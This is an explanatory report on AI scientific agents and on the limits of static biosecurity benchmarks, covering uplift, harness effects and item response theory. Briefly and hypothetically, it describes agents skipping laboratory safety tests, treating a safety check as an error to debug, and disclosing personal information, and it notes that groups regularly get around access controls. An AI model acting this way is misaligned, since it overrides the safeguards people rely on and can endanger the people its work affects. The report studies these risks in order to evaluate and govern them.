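# AI Research Agents and the Limits of Static Safety Benchmarks

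## What a scientific agent is and what a static benchmark measures

A scientific agent is a large language model inside software that lets it plan a research task, call tools, read the results and act again. Such agents search the literature, write and debug analysis code, run simulations and, in a few laboratories, send commands to robots. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with one scored answer to each, and it does not change in response to what the model does. Most safety benchmarks for language models still have this form, which suits a chat model because its whole output is an answer. The score is much harder to interpret when the same model can also act.

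A chemist might want to use stock solutions to run two textbook reactions that join carbon fragments into larger molecules. A chat model can write a procedure for this, but its involvement ends there. The chemist finds out whether the procedure is right by reading it closely or trying it.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned two chemical reactions and used a liquid-handling robot to run them. Coscientist searched the web for the reactions and their conditions, chose reagents, calculated volumes and wrote a script for the robot. The script used the wrong name for a command to the robot's heating and shaking module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. A test that scored only this first script would have recorded a failure. Coscientist then looked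 up the command in the robot's documentation and corrected the script, which ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions. People carried the plates but made none of the decisions.

### The parts and the loop

Coscientist is simple enough to show what an agent consists of. Its model was GPT-4, a trained network with fixed weights. The harness is everything a developer adds to the weights to make an agent: instructions, memory, tools and control software. Coscientist's central module was an ordinary GPT-4 chat session whose instructions listed four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, consulting documentation and carrying out an experiment. These commands called the tools. The conversation served as memory, and the software added each command's output to it as if the user had typed it. The environment was everything the commands read or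 acted on, including web pages, an isolated computing container and coloured liquids on the robot's deck.

The loop of plan, act, observe and revise is easiest to follow in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from the same period that also used GPT-4. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, instructed the model to write a "thought" about where the task stands and what should come next, then the name of a tool and an input for it. The program then stops the text generation, runs the tool and adds the result under the label "Observation". The model repeats this cycle until it writes a final answer. ChemCrow's draft syntheses often failed the robotic platform's automatic checks, for example because they specified too little solvent. ChemCrow read the error report, changed the quantity and tried again until the procedure passed, which a person would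 normally have to do.

The model produces only text. The harness turns some of that text into actions and turns the results back into text, so the same sentence can trigger no action in one harness and command a robot in another.

Harnesses have grown since then. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes "skills", often plain text files, in which scientists write down how they want a task done. Models already have much textbook knowledge but lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Skill files give models some of this knowledge.

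Much laboratory software that uses a language model is not an agent. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) distinguishes agents from copilots and workflow engines. An agent selects the steps of an analysis and revises them as results come in. A copilot suggests code or explanations and leaves the user to run the analysis; it typically fails by giving plausible but unsupported advice. A workflow engine runs a pipeline that someone specified in advance, and it can run an unsuitable pipeline without error. Pham and Hy reserve the full label of agent for systems that pursue a goal over several steps, keep track of intermediate results and leave a record that others can inspect. The boundary is still a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh, in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, prefers to profile each system on autonomy, generality, goal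 complexity and causal efficacy, which is roughly its power to change things around it.

### From Coscientist to late 2026

ChemCrow and Coscientist both date from 2023, though the journal version of the ChemCrow paper followed in 2024. ChemCrow had 18 expert-designed tools. It used a robotic synthesis platform at IBM to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts. Bran and colleagues noted that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result. ChemCrow also helped chemists find a new light-absorbing molecule, though its absorption peak was at 336 nanometres and they had wanted 369.

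Biomni is a biomedical research agent from Stanford University. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, had a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 biomedical fields and extract the tools, databases and software that the research required, instead of picking a short list by hand. Human experts then checked the tools. The resulting environment has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni retrieves the ones that suit a question, drafts a plan and carries it out by writing code, so it can combine steps in ways that a fixed menu of commands would not allow. In one case, a researcher gave it 458 files of wearable-sensor data and an open-ended question about body temperature. According to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), the analysis took 40 minutes, and senior author Jure Leskovec estimates that a person would have needed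 at least 60 hours. *Science* published the Biomni paper in July 2026, by which time more than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype. The medical reference service epocrates pointed out that Biomni is still largely unable to perform physical experiments.

Newer systems run many agents at once or run for much longer. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that generate, criticise and refine hypotheses. Laboratory tests reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* confirmed some of its drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. Kosmos works for hours at a time, and *Speak to a Protein* reports that it reads thousands of papers and runs tens of thousands of lines of code per task. In October 2026, nearly 2,000 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind analysed results from 1,947 gene disruptions in about 7.7 million mouse-brain cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind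 Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) adds that the proposed explanations still need laboratory testing.

Those analyses were done entirely on a computer, or in silico. Work in a wet lab, with physical materials, is at an earlier stage, though it has also advanced since Coscientist. *Scientific slop* describes how Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, feeds laboratory results back into its reasoning. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a Google prototype that designs molecules, schedules the experiment on a liquid-handling robot, reads the result and changes the next round. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system at one stage appeared to have found better molecules, but control experiments showed that these did not really recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules,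 and the next round improved. Google's scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

How much of this is autonomous science is debatable. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Everyday use is even less autonomous. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists with a ChatGPT research plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A test of single answers matches much of that use reasonably well.

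### What the two kinds of test record

Static benchmarks in this area are usually either knowledge tests or refusal tests. A knowledge test checks whether a model answers scientific questions correctly, often by multiple choice. A refusal test gives the model requests that the test's designers consider harmful, and the grader records whether the model refuses, meaning that it declines to help with a request it judges harmful. The usual summary figure for a refusal test is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that receive substantive help, which many papers call the attack success rate. Both kinds of test are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they let researchers compare dozens of models on the same terms.

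Much of biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. This makes refusals hard to grade, because a vaccine researcher and someone with worse intentions may ask the same question in the same words. AI systems can also be dual-use. Boiko and colleagues held back Coscientist's full code and prompts for safety reasons until the United States had regulations for AI in science.

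In an agentic evaluation, the system acts through tools over several steps, and its score depends on what it did or produced. Evaluators work from the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, results and actions during one task. Pham and Hy distinguish "final-answer correctness" from "workflow correctness". An agent can reach the right answer through an indefensible analysis, or run every step without error on the wrong data. They reviewed 109 systems and 28 benchmarks or evaluation resources, and found that planning and tool use have advanced faster than ways to replay and independently check what the systems did.

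The Coscientist paper includes a small static test alongside the robot experiments. Boiko and colleagues asked several models for written syntheses of seven common compounds, including aspirin, and graded each answer from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure. GPT-4 with a search module was the only system to pass on ibuprofen, but it scored lower than some of the models without web access on two other compounds. So the search module, which is part of the harness, changed scores on fixed questions but did not always raise them.

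The choice of grader also matters. Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks and had four expert chemists and a second language model judge the results. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, while the language model preferred plain GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete but contained errors that the chemists caught. Language models have improved a lot since, and current graders may well do better. But a grader that sees only the finished text can judge little besides how convincing it is. Seeing the agent's trajectory as well would let it check the text against tool outputs.

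### Capability, willingness and risk

People take a safety score to measure at least three different things: capability, willingness and risk. Capability is what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform. Knowledge tests try to measure the part of capability that a system can show in an answer. Willingness is what the system will do when asked, and refusal tests sample it for one set of wordings. Risk is how likely and how severe harm is in the world. It depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they already know, which materials they can get and who might stop them. No list of questions measures these factors.

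A model's knowledge, its compliance with harmful requests, and the risk it poses can easily vary independently. A capable model may refuse a request, so that its knowledge is useful only to someone who can bypass the refusal. Another model may comply with every harmful request but give answers too poor to help anybody, so its high compliance rate exaggerates the danger. A perfect score on a knowledge test indicates little added risk if the same facts are in any library. Linking a model's answers to their consequences requires a measure of uplift, the improvement in a person's performance with AI over what the same person could do with ordinary resources. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group without the AI.

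The gap between a static benchmark score and risk is wider for agents, because the score depends on the model and the prompt, while risk depends on the model, harness, tools, environment, length of the run and user. Studies of agents on benign research tasks already show how much each of these factors can matter.

Huang and colleagues tested a base model without tools and Biomni on 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The base model got 6.0 per cent right and Biomni 17.3 per cent. These scores amount to roughly three and nine correct answers, too few to give the exact ratio much weight. On eight more realistic research tasks, Biomni's average relative gain over the base model was 402 per cent, though a few tasks with very low starting scores could have inflated that figure. Its lead over a simpler agent that could also call functions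 and run code was only 43 per cent, which suggests that most of the gain came from being able to act at all. The choice of model also matters. On a test suite from the Biomni team, the agent framework in *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) averaged 76.07 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33.63 with the small open model Qwen3-8B.

None of these tasks is dangerous, and skill at finding disease genes does not measure skill at causing disease. But the tasks do show that a bare model's score can be a poor guide to what the system containing it can do. The score can also be a poor guide to what the system will refuse to do, because a harness can change how often the model refuses and can add safeguards of its own. ChemCrow's software stopped whenever a molecule turned out to be a controlled chemical, and a test of GPT-4 alone would have missed that safeguard.

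Length and environment matter because the agent gets results back as it works. Biomni takes between 6 and 24 steps on a typical task, and each result can change the next step. Google's myoglobin run looked like a success until the control results came in, so its score would have depended on when it was graded. The user matters too. Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist the toy problem of locating three dyes on a plate from light measurements. It succeeded, but only after being prompted to think about how different colours absorb light. A user who didn't know to give that hint might have seen the agent fail.

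Researchers often call abilities or risks of this kind emergent. Boiko and colleagues write that Coscientist's capabilities "emerge when LLMs gain access to relevant research tools". Here the word means that an ability or risk appears when the parts are combined, which is separate from the much-disputed idea that abilities jump suddenly as developers train larger models. The mechanism can be ordinary. Bran and colleagues noted that the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not reliably multiply two five-digit numbers or turn a systematic chemical name into a structure. Existing software did both exactly, but a chemist had to know which program to use and what to type into it. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to such software and could then do things that neither did unaided.

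## How planning, tool use and debugging change the risk

An agent differs from a chat model in five abilities that affect risk: planning, choosing tools, running simulations, debugging and controlling equipment. Each replaces work a person used to do, and its effect on risk depends a good deal on how hard that person was to find. As a harmless example, suppose a small company wants to know which of several versions of a laundry enzyme cleans best in cold water.

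### What each ability replaces

An agent that can plan takes over the project leader's job of breaking the goal into tasks, putting them in order and changing course when one fails. For the enzyme, this is an afternoon's work, but a large project needs a team and people to manage it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes and has probably held back terrorist groups too. It forecasts that, in the longer term, a covert group could be smaller if agents could do the work of several specialists. It is hard to see how anyone could test this forecast directly.

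An agent that chooses and runs tools can do the work of a computational specialist. Much of modern biology relies on biological design tools, which are specialised programs or AI models that predict or design proteins, genes and other biological molecules. Without an agent, users often have to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes in its July 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* how agents may come to coordinate several of these tools in one workflow.

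*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, tested seven leading models as agents to see how much of this they could do. Many scored at or near 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question described a research scenario and they had to work out what it called for, and refusals did not fully explain the drop. The agents could operate two real tools on small tasks, but most could not do so consistently. Failures often came from mishandled data or trouble working unsupervised, and adding biological detail to the prompt did not reliably help.

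Simulations replace some of the trial and error in the lab. An agent could rank hundreds of enzyme variants overnight and leave a company only five to make and test, but the ranking is still a set of predictions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats predicting what a molecule does, improving an existing one, designing a working protein and constructing a viable organism as distinct technical achievements. It also describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules, and that listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. Producing the list did not require making any of the molecules, and it does not show that anyone could make them.

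An agent that can debug does the job of an experienced colleague who looks at an error and knows what to try next. Coscientist did this on a small scale when it corrected its robot command. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined failed runs and found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action. The agents still struggled when the environment gave them no clear feedback.

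An agent that controls laboratory equipment can do work that would otherwise require manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* calls this skill "somatic" tacit knowledge, and suggests that more advanced laboratory robots could make some of it unnecessary. The user would then need access to a robot, which is easier for a company or a university to get than for one person at home. The Frontier Model Forum points to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, as one way that could change.

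### Ten steps, with and without a retry

Debugging can make an agent much more likely to finish a long project. Suppose the enzyme project has ten steps and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Now suppose the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same 90 per cent chance of success. The chance that both attempts fail is 1 per cent, so the chance of finishing the project rises to 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. The agent has the same knowledge of biology in both cases, and a test that scored only first attempts would give it 90 per cent per step in both.

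The gain is larger still for longer projects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number is log *s* divided by log *p*. At 90 per cent per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing about seven steps. The single retry raises the success rate to 99 per cent per step, which increases that number to 69.

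These figures generously assume that the agent detects every error, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that problems at one step do not spread to the next. They also assume that a retry is possible, but at the lab bench a failed step may use up the sample.

Detection is probably the weakest of these. Crashes produce an error message, but the agent can easily miss a mistake such as reading the wrong column of data, because the script still runs to the end. If the agent notices only half of its errors, the chance of a correct result falls from 90 to 57 per cent. About 5 per cent of runs then stop at a step that has failed twice, and the other 38 per cent finish with a hidden mistake. Asking the model to check its own work may not help much. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that models do not reliably become more accurate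 when they correct their own reasoning without an outside check, and can get worse. Correction works better when something external, such as a test or a second source, shows what went wrong.

Second attempts are also less independent than the example assumes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data, in which 26 AI systems attempted 228 software tasks, usually several times each. If the runs had been independent, with a chance of success set by the system and the task's length, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, because something about that task is too hard for it. These were fresh runs of whole tasks, though, and an agent that has just read an error message has more information. If a second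 attempt at a failed step worked only half the time, the ten-step project would succeed 60 per cent of the time, even if the agent detected every failure.

Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%. When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. However, in each of four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that doubling the number of steps made the model less accurate on the same opening steps. Much of this drop came from the longer lists in the prompt.

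Success rates for whole tasks cannot show how failures build up within a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for every minute of work the task would take a human. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found them four to six times shorter. According to Zhao's analysis, a gap that wide could come equally well from constant failure rates that differ from task to task or from rates that rise during each task. Telling these explanations apart requires step-by-step records of what the agent did. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems right. The ten-step example shows how much depends on feedback, but it is a poor guide to any particular agent's success rate.

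### Three kinds of harm

A more reliable agent is more useful to everyone, including people who would misuse it. It can contribute to harm in three ways: deliberate misuse, laboratory accidents and unwanted actions by the agent itself.

In deliberate misuse, someone uses the agent to try to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases involving biology. According to the news outlet KEYT, Anthropic also counted about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, but could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. So even a company with the usage records cannot always tell misuse from ordinary research.

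Accidents can happen without bad intent. Chan and colleagues use "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for accidental exposure, release or harm arising from legitimate research. Refusal tests measure something about biosecurity but almost nothing about biosafety, because the request that leads to an accident may be one the model should help with.

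An unwanted action is something an agent does that its user did not want. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that aims for efficiency, so it skips necessary laboratory safety tests and goes straight to animal testing. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports real cases in which people's interactions with self-driving laboratories, where software chooses and runs the experiments, have led to unintended actions such as the disclosure of personal information. It also notes that when agents act across several institutions, it becomes unclear who is accountable for a decision.

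Debugging can contribute to all three. It can keep a malicious project going after a failure that would otherwise have ended it. In an honest laboratory, an agent might treat a safety check as another error to fix. An agent that misses half of its mistakes will give people results that look finished, and they will act on some of them.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in August 2026, argues that policymakers have concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. It gives three reasons. Laboratory accidents are a persistent, well-documented source of harm in both weapons programmes and legitimate research. AI is enabling people to do more in biology and increasing the number who try. AI may also spread the work to "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are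 benign or ambiguous but who work at the edge of normal safety procedures or outside them.

The argument is plausible, but more experiments do not have to mean more accidents. The number of accidents is the number of experiments multiplied by the accident rate, and AI could lower the rate by catching errors in protocols or keeping people away from hazardous steps. If the number of experiments doubled and the rate halved, the number of accidents would stay the same. One of GovAI's four priorities is a central registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, which would help show whether the rate is rising or falling. Another is containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must halt for review. In the ten-step example, those conditions would determine when an agent should not retry. GovAI also wants biosafety certification to be a condition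 of access to the riskiest models, and wants insurers, funders and investors to take safety standards into account. It presents these proposals as a foundation for measures against misuse, which is rarer than accidents but often more severe.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

The Frontier Model Forum divides the risk from combining agents with biological design tools into two parts. Agents may lower barriers to entry, so that more people can do what experts can already do. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping capable people do things that would otherwise be impractical, either through better design or by joining many tools into one long workflow.

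Tool selection and debugging mostly lower barriers for beginners, since an expert could do both without an agent. Large-scale simulation does more to extend what experts can do, because none could search so many designs by hand. Planning can do either, depending on whether it guides a beginner or lets a skilled team take on a bigger project.

The two effects need different tests. Uplift trials with novices can measure a lower barrier, but a higher ceiling would show up only in the work of experts, and there may be no existing result to compare that work with. The Forum's brief draws on conversations with experts and calls its concerns preliminary. It describes most routes to harm as things that agents "may" or "could" do.

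### Who gains the most

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that participants in the debate have confused informational assistance, which gives a person answers to act on, with executable scientific agency, which gets the work done through software or robots. According to the paper, current agents are increasingly good at organising structured work, planning over many steps and operating automated workflows, but remain weak at hands-on laboratory skills, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore help some people much more than others. The paper concludes that the near-term concern is groups that can pair agents with suitable infrastructure, especially well-funded non-state groups, and some forms of agricultural misuse.

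The ten-step example helps explain why infrastructure matters so much. Retrying a step helps little unless the agent can tell that it has failed. An automated laboratory returns measurements and error codes, while a beginner at a bench may have only a slightly cloudy tube that neither the beginner nor the agent can interpret. The same agent could therefore get most of the benefit of debugging in an automated laboratory and very little when guiding a beginner.

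Chan and colleagues reach a similar view. They expect lone actors to gain information and troubleshooting help but to remain limited by their expertise and by physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest improvement in their capabilities could have greater consequences. These expectations are the reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers warn against directly comparing the existing estimates of uplift because they come from very different kinds of test.

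Many specialists worry more about non-experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The RAND results also offer some support for this view. If extra biological detail in the prompt does not reliably improve an agent's work, experts may have less of an advantage on computer tasks than expected.

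Anthropic's misuse cases suggest the opposite. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company concluded that groups linked to "state actors of concern" are doing substantial dual-use research and regularly get around its access controls. But these cases show who used the model and got caught, not who gained the most.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain. Suppose the enzyme project has five steps on a computer and five at the bench, with the following invented success rates. A novice has a 50 per cent chance at every step, so finishes about 0.1 per cent of the time. An agent that raises each computer step to 99 per cent but doesn't help with the bench work increases the novice's chance of finishing to 3 per cent. A well-equipped group starts at 80 per cent on each computer step and 95 per cent on each bench step, and finishes 25 per cent of the time. The same agent raises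 that to 74 per cent. The novice's chances improve thirtyfold and the group's only threefold, but the group gains far more in percentage points.

On these numbers, the position paper is right about the individual actor. Total risk also depends on how many actors there are, and with more than about 17 novices for every group, the novices would account for most of the additional successes. The result also depends heavily on the novice's success rate at each bench step. If the agent could also raise that rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the novice's overall chance of success would rise from 3 to 31 per cent. Trials with novices have so far found much larger gains on computer tasks than at the bench, which supports the position paper for now.

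## What fixed question sets can no longer tell us

How much an agent helps its user depends partly on how much science its model knows, which developers have mostly measured with fixed sets of questions. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The most common tests were automatically graded question sets, most often WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Many of the questions in such sets are now too easy to distinguish leading models. Some hard questions still distinguish them, but a model that answers these correctly may be unable to do the work they describe.

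### Three question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is the percentage a model gets right, so blind guessing scores about 25%. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first mapped out how an attacker might proceed. Academics and consultants then wrote questions on what the attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing dangerous facts would have defeated the benchmark's purpose, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, is closely related to them or is one component of them.

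WMDP is also used to test "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses hazardous knowledge and keeps the rest. A drop in the WMDP score is supposed to show that the method worked. The 2024 paper counts 4,157 questions, but researchers now use smaller sets. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Scores on the biology questions have bunched together. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models with downloadable weights, three of which scored between 83 and 87 per cent. The top two, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, were a tenth of a point apart, and each score had a margin of error of nearly two points.

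FutureHouse, the organisation behind the Robin agent, built LAB-Bench to test whether models would make useful biology research assistants. Its multiple-choice questions cover DNA and protein sequences, laboratory protocols, cloning and the reading of figures. For the ProtocolQA section, the designers planted errors in public protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

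By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. They did not yet think this of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The VCT has 322 questions about practical virology, many with images, and most concern experiments that have gone wrong. It is designed to cover tacit knowledge and to use questions whose answers are not on the internet. A model gets credit only if it selects all the correct statements in a list. With five statements, a blind guess would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

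Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on VCT questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the best score today is probably higher. SecureBio has also revised the test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, uses a July 2026 version with 279 questions.

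### How a test runs out

A saturated test can make two models look equally capable when they are not. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the company's Nova 1.0 Pro and newer Nova 2.0 Lite both score about 82 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. On the VCT, Nova 1.0 Pro scores 15 per cent and Nova 2.0 Lite scores 29 per cent.

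Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, explains how this happens. A normal test score counts correct answers. Item response theory instead places test-takers and questions on a single scale, so that it can compare the ability of one with the difficulty of the other. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

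Here P is the probability that the test-taker answers correctly, exp is the exponential function, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper on student learning data, defines the question's difficulty, b, as the ability at which a student has a 50 per cent chance of success. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. When a is high, test-takers with ability just below b usually fail and those just above it usually pass. *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) suggests that low discrimination may come from ambiguous wording or from a question that mixes unrelated skills.

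The amount a question reveals about ability, which statisticians call its information, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

For a given discrimination a, a question provides the most information when P, the model's probability of answering correctly, is one half, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. If a is 1.5 and the question's difficulty matches the model's ability, P is 0.5 and the question provides 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56 units of information. If the question's difficulty is three units below the model's ability, P is about 0.989 and the information falls to about 0.024. It would take 23 of these easy questions to provide as much information as one matched question.

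Suppose one test has 100 matched questions and another has 100 of the easy ones. The model should get about 50 right on the first and 99 on the second. A second model, half a unit more able, should get about 68 on the first and between 99 and 100 on the second. The models' scores therefore differ by 18 questions on the first test but by only about half a question on the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. A question three units too hard is just as uninformative as one three units too easy.

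Real question sets depart from these formulas. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time, but the two-parameter formula lets P fall to zero. Information also adds up across questions only if they are independent, and ten questions about one technique overlap. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how quickly the returns to extra questions diminish.

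If the answer key is wrong for 10 per cent of the questions, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 90 per cent, and developers may think there is still room to improve. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) found that scores on WMDP's biology questions levelled off well below 100 per cent, and suggested that saturation and errors in the data might both be responsible. Item response theory can help find such errors, because more capable models tend to do worse than weaker ones on a question with a wrong key, which gives the question a negative discrimination parameter (*a*).

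Tests of safe behaviour have redundant questions too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They could estimate the three main traits behind the scores almost as well with 25 well-chosen questions per trait as with all 5,000-plus questions. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked the language models very similarly, so averaging the two benchmarks' scores largely counts the same behaviour twice.

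One remedy is to choose questions to suit each model, as some computerised exams do for people. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) did this with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and got more valid and stable results with a fiftieth of the questions. This approach works only while the set contains questions hard enough for the best models.

### The questions that still work

In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory and a taxonomy for interpreting the results to examine what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" still separates models. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks with a theoretical connection to real-world risk.

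The best reason to think question sets are still useful is that their hardest questions can still show progress, but an overall average can hide much of it. Suppose a test has 80 questions that every leading model gets right and 20 hard ones. If a new model answers 12 of the hard questions correctly, up from 6, its total rises only from 86 to 92. That looks like a small gain, even though the model doubled the score on the only questions that still distinguish leading models.

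A middling average can also hide how many questions are still informative. A score of 52 per cent on the VCT could mean that GPT-5.5 had roughly even odds on every question, in which case nearly all of them would be informative about the model. It could also mean that the model always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, in which case hardly any would be. Only results for individual questions can show which is closer to the truth, and developers usually publish just the total.

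Item response theory was designed for exams with many human candidates, and its use on AI models is open to question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the models' abilities may bunch together. However, a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the standard versions of the theory fit AI benchmark data well. RAND's broad finding is probably safer than any exact estimate of a question's difficulty. Even without a statistical model, it is clear that a question every system gets right cannot rank them.

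New question sets can still be hard. *LifeSciBench*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has about 750 life-science tasks, each with expert-written grading criteria. The best of five models, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1 per cent. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. Those tasks can't yet show which model is better, but they will as models improve.

Test designers can also ask about unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. The model cannot have memorised the answers, but 21 results are too few to detect small differences in performance.

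A comparison with human experts can stop distinguishing between models before they can answer every question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every expert on the VCT, and GPT-5.5 later did the same. A better model will also rank above all the experts, so the comparison won't show how much better it is, even if it still gets half the questions wrong.

### From a score to a risk

A question can separate models well and still measure something other than risk. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading an AI safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. A high VCT score supports the claim that a model can pick out the right explanations for a failed virology experiment, but it does not establish that a person with the model's help would get the experiment to work.

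WMDP does worse on this test. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, compared scores on safety benchmarks with estimates of each model's general reasoning and safety. WMDP scores correlated strongly with general reasoning (an absolute value of 0.89) but had no significant correlation with safety. Better reasoning may well make a model more useful to an attacker, but an ordinary test could also have shown that the model reasoned better. Ho and Berg also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, and rated the VCT as much more informative about real risk.

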